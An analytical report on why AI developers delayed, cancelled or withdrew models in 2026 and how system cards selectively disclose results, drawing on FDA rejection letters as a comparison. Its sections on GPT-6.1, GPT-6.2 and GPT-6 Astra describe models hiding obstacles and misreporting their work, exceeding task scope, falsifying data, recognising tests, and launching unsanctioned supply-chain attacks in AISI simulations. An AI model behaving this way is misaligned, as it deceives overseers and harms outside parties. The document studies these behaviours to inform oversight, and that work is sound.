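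Outlets disagreed on what kind of release change this was. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), called it a delay. That is partly right, because OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, a few weeks after the date planned for 6.1. But GPT-6.1 Astra itself never came out, so that release was cancelled.

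Readers can also test Jain's explanation against the November release. If those two faults were bad enough to stop one model, the next Astra should do better on both, or OpenAI should explain why they now matter less.

OpenAI published a card with the new model. According to the card's overview, as summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measure work as an agent. GPT-6.1 Astra had been worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope, so a return to the older model's level would be an improvement. The improvement would be modest, because GPT-6 Astra itself carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, as AISI reported on the day of the cancellation, according to Jackson.

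The prediction was wrong about honest reporting. The same overview concedes that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that holds up a task. The size of the problem is less clear. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a trade-press report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests, but could not determine which model it was being compared with.

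So in September OpenAI cancelled a model partly because it misreported its work more than GPT-6 Astra did, and in November it released a model that, on a very similar measure, also did worse than GPT-6 Astra. That rules out the simplest reading of Jain's explanation, that OpenAI will not ship an Astra that is less honest about its work than the last one. It leaves several others:

- GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI may tolerate a small decline but not a large one.
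- The scope problem may have been the decisive one, or the two together.
- Leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than misreporting an action, and the two cards may not measure the same thing.
- OpenAI applied what it calls its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra, and may have decided that they made up for the fault.
- After weeks without a new flagship, OpenAI may have accepted in November what it had refused in September.

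The first and last of these have very different implications for how far to trust OpenAI, and GPT-6.1 Astra's scores would help a lot in telling them apart. However, OpenAI has published no card for that model, which was cancelled, and the overview's comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra.

Experience since the release also casts some doubt on the scope repair. Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that "mission creep" was common and that the model often struggled to work out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's reading of mostly negative feedback, and a model can misunderstand a request without knowingly going beyond it. Still, the report is disappointing because OpenAI had cancelled the model's predecessor for overstepping.

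### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on the company's website that it was holding back its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay gives researchers six more weeks to develop protections. Six weeks from the announcement is about January 11, 2027, but Amodei wrote that the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

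Johnson's summary describes one decision with two reasons: bad actors were more likely to misuse the model without matching safeguards, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. But the passages Johnson quotes from the essay describe two decisions, each with its own reason. Anthropic paused the general release of "new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, filters like the ones on Fable 5, were not good enough. It also limited its own employees' use of "a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This second decision is mainly about what the model might do inside the company. Only the first is a release change, so a reader who copied the summary onto the coding sheet would give the public delay a reason that may belong to the internal restriction.

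The essay names the part that failed, which is more informative than "safety concerns", but it doesn't give a result. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and outsiders can't look up that standard. Readers also can't assume that a rule forced the delay. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but Axios notes that it softened that language in February. A voluntary delay may reflect better on Anthropic than a compulsory one, but the reason for it is harder to check.

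The passages are also vague about what would have happened otherwise. Amodei mentions "pushing back some model launches" without naming the models or giving their planned dates. The pause was "recent" at the time of the essay, so the decision could have come days or weeks earlier.

Amodei was open about having a second purpose. The essay argues for slowing AI development, preferably by pausing training until safeguards catch up, and suggests that new legislation could let a federal body decide when a pause is warranted. It presents Anthropic's restraint as an example that should push the rest of the industry in the same direction. The stated reason may still be true, since a company can have weak filters and also want to set an example. But Anthropic would have liked a safety reason for the delay whatever the real cause was, and the essay would read much the same if the model had also been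 behind schedule.

Better evidence may come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic has given them what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, so any of them could say whether the filters were really below standard in November. When the model is released, its system card could also report how the filters performed before and after the extra six weeks. If Anthropic publishes only the final score, readers will learn that the filters work but won't know whether they were the reason for the delay.

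### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June withdrawal has the best-documented cause of the four decisions. On June 12, Anthropic stated that the US government had directed it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. The company and the government disagreed about whether the order was justified, so their agreement that it existed is strong evidence.

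The order does not fully explain the shutdown, because it covered only foreign nationals and Anthropic shut off the models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, attributes the wider shutdown to the breadth of the ban, which applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own staff. Sorting every customer by nationality at once would have been very hard. That reason is convincing, but Anthropic still chose to cut off American customers in response to the order, so the coding sheet should list both the government and Anthropic as deciders.

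Unusually, there is also independent evidence of what would have happened without the order. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. Anthropic would therefore almost certainly have kept selling the model.

People disagree about why the government did it. The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around the built-in limits on dangerous use. Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the concern, described it as a narrow one about a possible way past the limits on certain cybersecurity tasks, and complained that it had received no detailed written support for it.

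Several facts fit the government's account. The government restored Mythos 5 first to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, which makes sense if the worry was about who had access to the model. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 on June 30, it also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity. These measures address the problem the government had named.

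Other facts suggest a wider dispute. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which sounds like more than closing a loophole. Bove's account of the settlement mentions closer cooperation but not a fix for the jailbreak. A jailbreak works just as well for an American, but the order applied only to foreigners, probably because export controls are about foreign access.

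The administration would have cited national security whether it was worried about a jailbreak or wanted to make a stubborn company comply, and it may have had both motives. A technical finding from before June 12 would be better evidence of its motives than any later statement, but in June Anthropic complained that it had not been given one in detail.

### Cancellation as publicity

Some people doubt any company that says its model is too dangerous to release. They suspect it says so to make the model sound powerful. Jackson expected this response to the GPT-6.1 Astra news, and grants that dramatic talk from AI executives has helped make their products look impressive.

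Jackson replies that the cancellation hurt OpenAI. Users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The news broke the day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, when a company would normally want something new to show. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI must have known that. Axios found similar unease among Anthropic's investors, some of whom reportedly wanted Amodei to tone down the warnings, although another considered them credible.

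These costs are real but easy to overstate. Users can promise on social media to switch to a rival without doing it, and the report Jackson links to on nervous investors is about Asian chip stocks, whose owners are not necessarily OpenAI's backers. The cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it sounds. According to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post from early September, GPT-6.1 already existed by then and could largely be trained within a week. OpenAI kept the base model and had a new Astra on sale 50 days after the cancellation.

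The content of OpenAI's statement is better evidence against a publicity stunt. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating could work as an advertisement, because a model that is too good at hacking sounds powerful. But saying that a model oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did mostly makes it sound unreliable. That would put off businesses that might pay for an agent to work unsupervised, and it might lead them to question the models already on sale.

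None of this addresses the possibility that OpenAI dropped the model for an ordinary business reason and used real but minor test results to explain it. The model might have been disappointing or too expensive to run. OpenAI would then have lost customers and had an awkward DevDay whatever reason it gave, and a safety explanation would have limited the damage. The price comparison in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, so it had not halted the whole generation. That doesn't settle the question, because Sol costs customers a fifth of what GPT-6 Astra did, and a company short of computing power would hold back its most expensive model first. Jain's explanation is still the most likely one, because it is specific and unflattering, but the lost customers and awkward DevDay add less to its credibility than Jackson suggests.

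### What a study of cards alone would miss

The table gives the coded answers for all four decisions.

| Decision (2026) | Reason given? | Rule, test or incident named | What would have happened otherwise | Who decided | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: new safeguards and a delay, released September 3 | Yes | Rule (Critical threshold) and incident (Hugging Face) | Earlier release, but no original date | OpenAI; no individual named | System card; company posts |
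| GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled, reported September 28 | Yes | Two kinds of test, on scope and on reporting | October launch in ChatGPT and Codex | OpenAI; Jain explained it | Press interviews |
| Anthropic's next model: six-week delay, announced November 30 | Yes | Weak misuse classifiers; no score or rule | Earlier launch, but no date | Anthropic; Amodei announced it | Chief executive's essay |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn June 12 | Yes | Government order over a suspected jailbreak | Sales would have continued | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | Government order; company statement |

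Every release decision in the table has a stated reason, but only one of those reasons appears in a system card. Someone who studied release decisions by collecting system cards would find the reason involving GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and miss the other three.

Readers who rely on system cards would miss these three decisions for different reasons. Fable 5 had a card, but Anthropic's June 25 revision of it didn't mention the suspension. Anthropic's delayed model may get a card in January that explains the delay. GPT-6.1 Astra will probably never have a card, because developers normally write them for models that ship. OpenAI says the website that hosts its cards covers "deployed AI systems".

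The GPT-6.1 generation is a clear example of this effect. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The public has no such document for the GPT-6.1 model that OpenAI considered too deceptive to release.

System cards are a poor source for judging whether safety frameworks ever stop a release. They leave out models that a company dropped because of a test result, or dropped for financial reasons without having to explain why. A count based on cards could therefore overstate or understate how often the frameworks stop releases.

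A better way to build the list would be to start with planned and rumoured releases, then look for a system card for each. News reports, company posts and government notices would supply most of the entries, and gaps in the version numbers would supply a few more. For example, a 6.1 generation with a Sol and a Terra but no Astra would be a reason to check what happened to Astra. Passing remarks by well-informed outsiders can also help. The LessWrong post mentioned GPT-6.1 more than three weeks before the Journal reported its cancellation.

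Even that list would probably overstate the share of cancellations made for safety reasons. A company has good reason to talk about a cancellation that makes it look careful, but little reason to mention one that makes it look incompetent. If nobody outside the company had heard of the model, it loses nothing by staying silent.

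## Finding what a card leaves out

True statements can mislead when a company publishes some results or reasons and withholds others, a practice called selective disclosure. For example, a company can give a true reason for a delay but leave out the main one, or publish a card with no false numbers that still gives readers the wrong idea of the model. Selective disclosure is harder to catch than a false statement because outsiders must find out that an unpublished test exists before they can check it.

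### Where the choices come in

What a card leaves out depends first on which tests the developer runs and which versions of them it uses. In its 2025 card for the model o3, OpenAI reported results on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with SecureBio's results from the version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who read only the card would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill that matters for biological weapons.

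OpenAI probably wasn't hiding anything, because SecureBio published its recommended method after the card came out and OpenAI stated which format it had used. But a company that wanted to show no progress on a dangerous skill could get that result without saying anything false, by picking the easier format.

The developer then decides which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tabulates published results for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine public benchmarks that cover areas such as bias, resistance to misuse and factual accuracy. Most of the entries are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine. Nearly all of the same developers published scores on the standard tests of ability. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run their own safety tests, so a model with empty entries may still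 have been tested, but the gaps prevent outsiders from comparing one company's model with another's.

How capable a model looks also depends on what the card compares it with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. SpaceXAI added stronger rivals to its hacking table, which made Grok 4.5 look less capable.

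Last, the developer chooses which reasons to name. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6 Astra safeguards, for example, leaves out the Hugging Face break-in. If a delay has three causes, a company can truthfully name any one of them, and it will usually name the one that makes it look best.

### When silence is bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller could easily reveal but doesn't.

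In the AI version of the argument, every developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and can either publish the true score or stay silent. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they will guess that its score is 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Readers then realise that only developers below 50 are silent and lower their guess to 25, so every developer above 25 gains by publishing. This repeats until only the very worst developers gain from silence. By this logic, if a system card leaves out a test result, the result was terrible.

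The argument depends on readers knowing that the developer has a score. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye worked out what happens when they don't. If half of all developers never ran the test and readers can't tell which half, developers with bad results can hide among those with none. With the same scores as before, developers who scored below about 41 stay silent, and readers treat every silent developer as if it had scored 41. About 29% of the silent developers are hiding a bad score. This greatly benefits a developer that scored 5, and it gives developers that never ran the test a slightly worse reputation than they deserve.

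If four in five developers had run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 31. Staying silent protects a developer less when readers are more confident that it has a result, so it is worth finding out which tests it ran.

Readers also have to infer bad news from silence, and many people don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other players to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

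Readers of system cards get very little feedback of this kind. When Google did not say whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers waited four months to learn that the pessimistic interpretation was right.

### Twenty tests, twelve reported

A small calculation shows how much a reader can learn from the number of tests. A hypothetical developer runs 20 tests on a new model, which does worse than its predecessor on 5 of them. The developer's card reports 12 of the tests and omits all 5 regressions.

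If the developer had picked the 12 at random, all 5 regressions would have had to land among the 8 unreported tests by luck. The first has 8 chances in 20 of doing so, the second 7 in 19, and so on:

(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) × (5/17) × (4/16) ≈ 0.0036

That is about 0.4%, so chance is a very poor explanation for why the card reports no regressions, and the reader can look for another. The figure alone doesn't prove that the developer was hiding bad news, because a company may have other reasons for choosing which tests to report. For example, all 5 regressions might be in biology, and the company might withhold every biology result, good or bad, for security reasons.

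A reader of the card can't do any of this, because the card shows 12 tests with 12 good results, and a developer with nothing to hide would publish the same thing after running 12 tests.

Knowing only that the developer ran 20 would already help. The reader could then work out how surprising the clean card would be for each possible number of regressions:

| Regressions among the 20 tests | Chance that 12 picked at random include none of them |
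|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

Four or five missing regressions could not be bad luck, though a single one easily could. The reader would also know that eight results exist and could ask for them by name or number. A developer could therefore do a lot to earn readers' trust in its card by adding one sentence that gives the total number of tests.

The same problem arises within a single test. A developer can run the test five times, or on five checkpoints, and publish only the most flattering score. Readers who don't know about the other four will assume that score is typical.

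### Listing the tests that should be there

Developers rarely say how many tests they ran, so a reader has to estimate the number by listing the tests one would expect to find. The previous model's card is the best place to start. The developer's safety framework may commit it to certain tests, competitors' cards show which tests are normal in the industry, and outside testers sometimes mention work that the developer doesn't. The card itself can also mention a test without giving its result.

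Each test on the list then gets one of three marks: result given, mentioned without a result, or missing. It helps to search for a test's subject as well as its name. A result may also be missing because it hasn't been published yet, so the list should include the date of the search.

A test that the developer reported for the last model but dropped for this one deserves the most attention, because the developer clearly knows how to run it. The developer may have an innocent reason for dropping it, such as older models already scoring close to 100%. If, to invent some figures, a company dropped a test 40% of the time after a bad result and 10% of the time after a good one, the likelihood ratio would be 4. A reader who had thought a bad result 20% likely would then think it 50% likely, which is a good reason to write to the company but not to accuse it of anything.

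Companies sometimes stop disclosing information they used to report. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon its training had used in 2024, but none of the three in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares successive releases from the same companies and finds that the companies reported on social impacts less often and in less detail over time, especially on bias and environmental effects.

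### What studies of the documents have found

Several groups of researchers have used fixed lists of topics to score what AI companies publish. Their results show which kinds of information are usually missing, so readers can tell which gaps are weak evidence about a particular company.

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models, from the sources of training data to whistleblower protections. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group averaging 36. The companies usually published risk tests but gave too little detail for others to repeat them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

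The average fell partly because the researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI. But some individual drops are too large to dismiss easily. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, while Anthropic lost only 5 on the same new questions.

None of the 100 questions is about why a release changed, so a company could score 100 without ever explaining a cancellation. The closest questions are about whether the company discloses the stages of a release and its risk thresholds.

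Mamirov and colleagues covered more models with much less labour. In their December 2025 study, software searched the web for documents on 50 models, and three language models decided by majority vote whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. The study cost less than $3. The documents lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200 across the 50 models, followed by 124 out of 200 on hallucinations and 116 out of 200 on child safety. OpenAI later gave deception, the topic with the biggest gap, as a reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

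These figures may be unreliable. The paper describes no human check of the scores, and "absent" can mean the search missed a document. The paper also counts 23 topics, but its table lists 36.

xAI also scored very differently in the two studies, with 14 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues and about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues. Both scores can be right because the studies covered different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks for safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's cards discuss. Wan and colleagues asked mostly about data, computing power, customers and company policies, which xAI does not disclose. A transparency score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the questions were, and neither score is much use for release decisions.

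Reed and colleagues looked at fewer documents more closely. They took three of the most detailed reports of the time, those for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked each chemical and biological test against STREAM, a reporting checklist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) sets out the checklist's 28 criteria in six categories. Two analysts usually scored each test separately before the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

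For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. No report met any of the other seven. On each developer's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. None of the three stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion about the model wrong. A developer that doesn't set such a standard in advance can decide after a bad score that it was acceptable.

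STREAM also includes two questions directly relevant to a release: how long the developer had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether its experts disagreed about them.

### What Evaluation Cards would add

A newer proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), would give every published result a standard record. Its public database collects scores from model cards, leaderboards and other sources. Each record identifies the model, the exact part of the benchmark, the scoring rule and who reported the score. It also has fields for the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For tests of agents, the record should also include the surrounding software, the test plan and any limits on the agent's time or attempts.

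Reuel and colleagues deliberately made every field in the standard optional. The database shows readers which fields a developer left blank, but it doesn't grade the developer.

Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers disclosed none.

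The database would not reveal that the developer with 20 tests had left eight unreported, because it is built from published results. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their list of planned tests before running them, would help. The standard has a field for a link to such a plan, but nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks.

### Drug companies and the FDA's refusal letters

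None of these studies can show how often AI companies leave out the real reasons for a decision, because researchers have no complete list of reasons to check against. Medical researchers have had such a list in the "complete response letter" that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a company when it declines to approve a drug, which gives the agency's reasons. For years the FDA kept these letters secret, and the public usually had to rely on what the company disclosed in a press release.

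Lurie and colleagues compared the letters with the press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), which covers all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a non-approval letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They split both kinds of document into separate statements, sorted these by subject and looked for matches.

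The letters contained 687 statements, and the press releases matched 93 of them (14%). The rate was about the same for statements on safety (15%) and on whether the drug worked (16%). For 11 letters the company issued no press release, which The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) likens to never publishing a clinical trial. For another 13, the press release matched none of the letter's statements. So for 24 of the 61 letters (39%), the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release.

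Companies were more open about requests for new trials than about higher death rates. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, 19 had a matching statement in the press release. A new trial takes years and a lot of money, so investors would have found out anyway. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. Companies made 16 of them public and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, or 5%.

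The FDA has since tried to publish its letters itself. In July 2025 it released more than 200, but these concerned products it had later approved, and most were already public (Wicks and Butler, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, 2025). In September it released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. In April 2026 the law firm Debevoise warned clients that investors could now check a company's statements against the FDA's reasons and sue over the differences (*FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)*, 2026). But the FDA paused the releases that month, after a drug company filed a petition complaining that the agency had failed to black out confidential business information. The pause was still in force in July (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters*,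 2026).

The 86% figure can't be taken as the share of reasons that AI companies omit. A press release is a page or two long, while a system card may run to hundreds of pages, so a company has less need to leave things out of a card and less excuse for doing so.

A more basic difference is that the FDA decides to refuse a drug and writes down why, which gives researchers a second document besides the company's. When an AI company delays its own model, it makes the decision and writes the only account of it. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 is an exception, and in that case the government and the company disagreed about how serious the danger was.

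The incentives also differ. A drug company loses money when people hear that a regulator found its product unsafe, so it plays down safety problems. An AI company that chooses to hold back a model has an incentive to emphasize safety, because that is usually the most flattering reason it can give. The reasons AI companies leave out may therefore be mostly commercial. The drug evidence is still relevant because companies explaining a setback in their own words left out most of the reasons, including some that concerned patients' deaths, when they could expect the fuller record to stay secret.

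### Good reasons to leave things out

Some omissions are justified. If a model explains during a test how to make a pathogen more contagious, publishing the transcript would spread the instructions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) raises this problem even for transcripts that developers share with outside evaluators, and suggests removing sensitive details that the evaluators don't need. Developers also have good reason to withhold an exact list of the attacks their monitoring misses, since it would be useful mainly to attackers. They also keep test questions private so that future models don't learn the answers in training.

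These reasons justify withholding details, but a developer can usually still say what kind of information it has withheld. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gives no example. Reed and colleagues complain that readers can't tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or for planning. Anthropic could have shown this by publishing one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out, as OpenAI has done.

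Where even that is too risky, someone outside the company can review the material and vouch for it. STREAM gives a developer credit for a detail withheld as sensitive if a third party attests to it. *Expanding External Access* sets out levels of disclosure to outside evaluators, and even the lowest includes telling them about conflicting results from the developer's own tests.

None of these arguments justifies hiding the number of tests. A developer could write, without helping anyone build a weapon, that it ran 20 tests, that the model did worse on 5, and that it is withholding 3 of those 5 results because they concern biological weapons. There are rare exceptions, such as a test whose name would reveal a new kind of attack, but the developer could still include that test in the total. Whatever the law allows a company to redact, readers should be more suspicious when a developer hides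 the existence of results than when it openly withholds their contents.

Trade secrets are the hardest case. A company has an ordinary commercial interest in not telling competitors how it trained a model or what the model costs to run. But if it delays a release, the main alternative to its stated reason may be a shortage of computing power, and it can fairly keep secret the figures that would confirm or rule that out. Readers can't insist on seeing those figures, and they shouldn't take the company's silence about computing power as a sign that it had enough.

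## Comparing a card with outside tests

Outside testers can fill some of these gaps because they choose what to measure, but they depend on the developer for access to the model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. When developers give access, they usually set conditions, which readers should know before comparing numbers.

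### The conditions of a test

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how one developer works with outside testers.

The first thing to look up is which checkpoint the outside testers used. OpenAI gives testers early checkpoints before a launch, as xAI did with Grok 4.20. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version", and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of how close it was to the final version.

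The length of outside testing also matters. Apollo's tests lasted three days, and on two of them it had fast access to a version whose written reasoning it could read. Tests that short can reveal a fault, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one setting, Astra showed that it had recognised the test. Given that and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

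The reader then needs to know which safeguards were off. A test without filters measures what the model will attempt, while a test with them is closer to what a customer would experience. OpenAI says that groups testing for hacking and biological risks got the model both with and without filters.

Fourth, publication terms can limit what outside testers report. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and one of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published requires testers to get written approval before publishing anything about their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and the terms of the agreement. So if a tester has published nothing about a model, the tester may have found nothing wrong, or OpenAI may not have approved what the tester wrote.

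Another excerpt has an exception that lets researchers publish results from the publicly available version without asking, so they can repeat a test after launch. That doesn't help with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never released. Under terms like these, anyone who tested it would need OpenAI's permission for two years to describe the results, and for longer if the results counted as trade secrets.

Finally, the developer may have been able to change the text. OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is reasonable, but the approval clause doesn't limit its refusals to those grounds. A system card's summary of an outside test is also the developer's text, so the tester's own report is the better source where one exists.

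OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Even so, a tester that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism.

Some outside assessments review a developer's own experiments instead of testing the model. For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is unusually good evidence of a developer's reasoning about its experiments, but it doesn't cover the reasoning behind the release.

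### OpenAI's evidence on Astra

In its September 3 card, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". The AI news site Transformer reported that OpenAI also promoted Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The card's alignment chapter compares Astra only with OpenAI's own models, so it can't support a claim about other developers' models.

The largest test simulated ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had both models produce a new final turn. Software simulated the responses of any tools they used. A monitoring model graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol.

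That gap is too large to be luck. But the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more incidents. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious incidents and only 42% of Astra's, both models would have had about 81 serious incidents. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning. A smaller drop would still mean that Astra reduced serious incidents by less than the reported half.

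### AISI's two sets of figures

AISI based its test on several incidents that summer in which AI agents, asked only to complete a hacking test, attacked real targets outside it. In each scenario, the model faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on. Other AI models simulate the computers and people, so no real person can be harmed. AISI turned off OpenAI's hacking filters to see what the model would attempt.

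OpenAI included the early results in its card. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

On September 28 AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, the accompanying technical report by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), reports that Astra tried to get malicious code into an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

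AISI made the simulation more realistic after the version of the test used for the card, because the model had too often noticed that the environment was fake. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Astra got worse between the two documents. The figures may also count different things. The 29% covers only the most severe stage of an attack, while OpenAI doesn't specify in the card how far an attack had to go to be among the 60.

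The results with clearer instructions are even easier to misread, because they come only from the 10 scenarios, out of 100, that had most often provoked attacks from Astra in early testing. In the September 28 report, AISI added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or 8%. If AISI had run the other 90 scenarios equally often and Astra had attacked in none of them, the rate would have been about 0.8%, close to the card's 0.4%.

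The main weakness of the test, which Souly and colleagues acknowledge, is that Astra sometimes justified an attack by arguing that its target was simulated. They think this may have driven some of the attacks, and can't rule out that it explains part of the increase over earlier models. But Astra also attacked targets it had just described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it called a 64-character string fake because it put the length at 63.

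AISI's account meets some of the five conditions. AISI says it tested Astra before the public release, with the filters off and access to the full reasoning. But OpenAI wrote in the launch-day card that AISI was still running follow-up experiments, so some of the later figures may date from after the launch. Souly and colleagues don't say in their main text how long AISI had the model or whether OpenAI reviewed the report. The contract excerpts may not apply, because OpenAI lists its work with government institutes separately.

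### How both results can be true

OpenAI's Codex test measured rare lapses in everyday engineering over a single turn. AISI measured what a model does over as many as 200 turns when it has run out of legitimate options on a hacking task. A model can therefore improve on OpenAI's test and get worse on AISI's.

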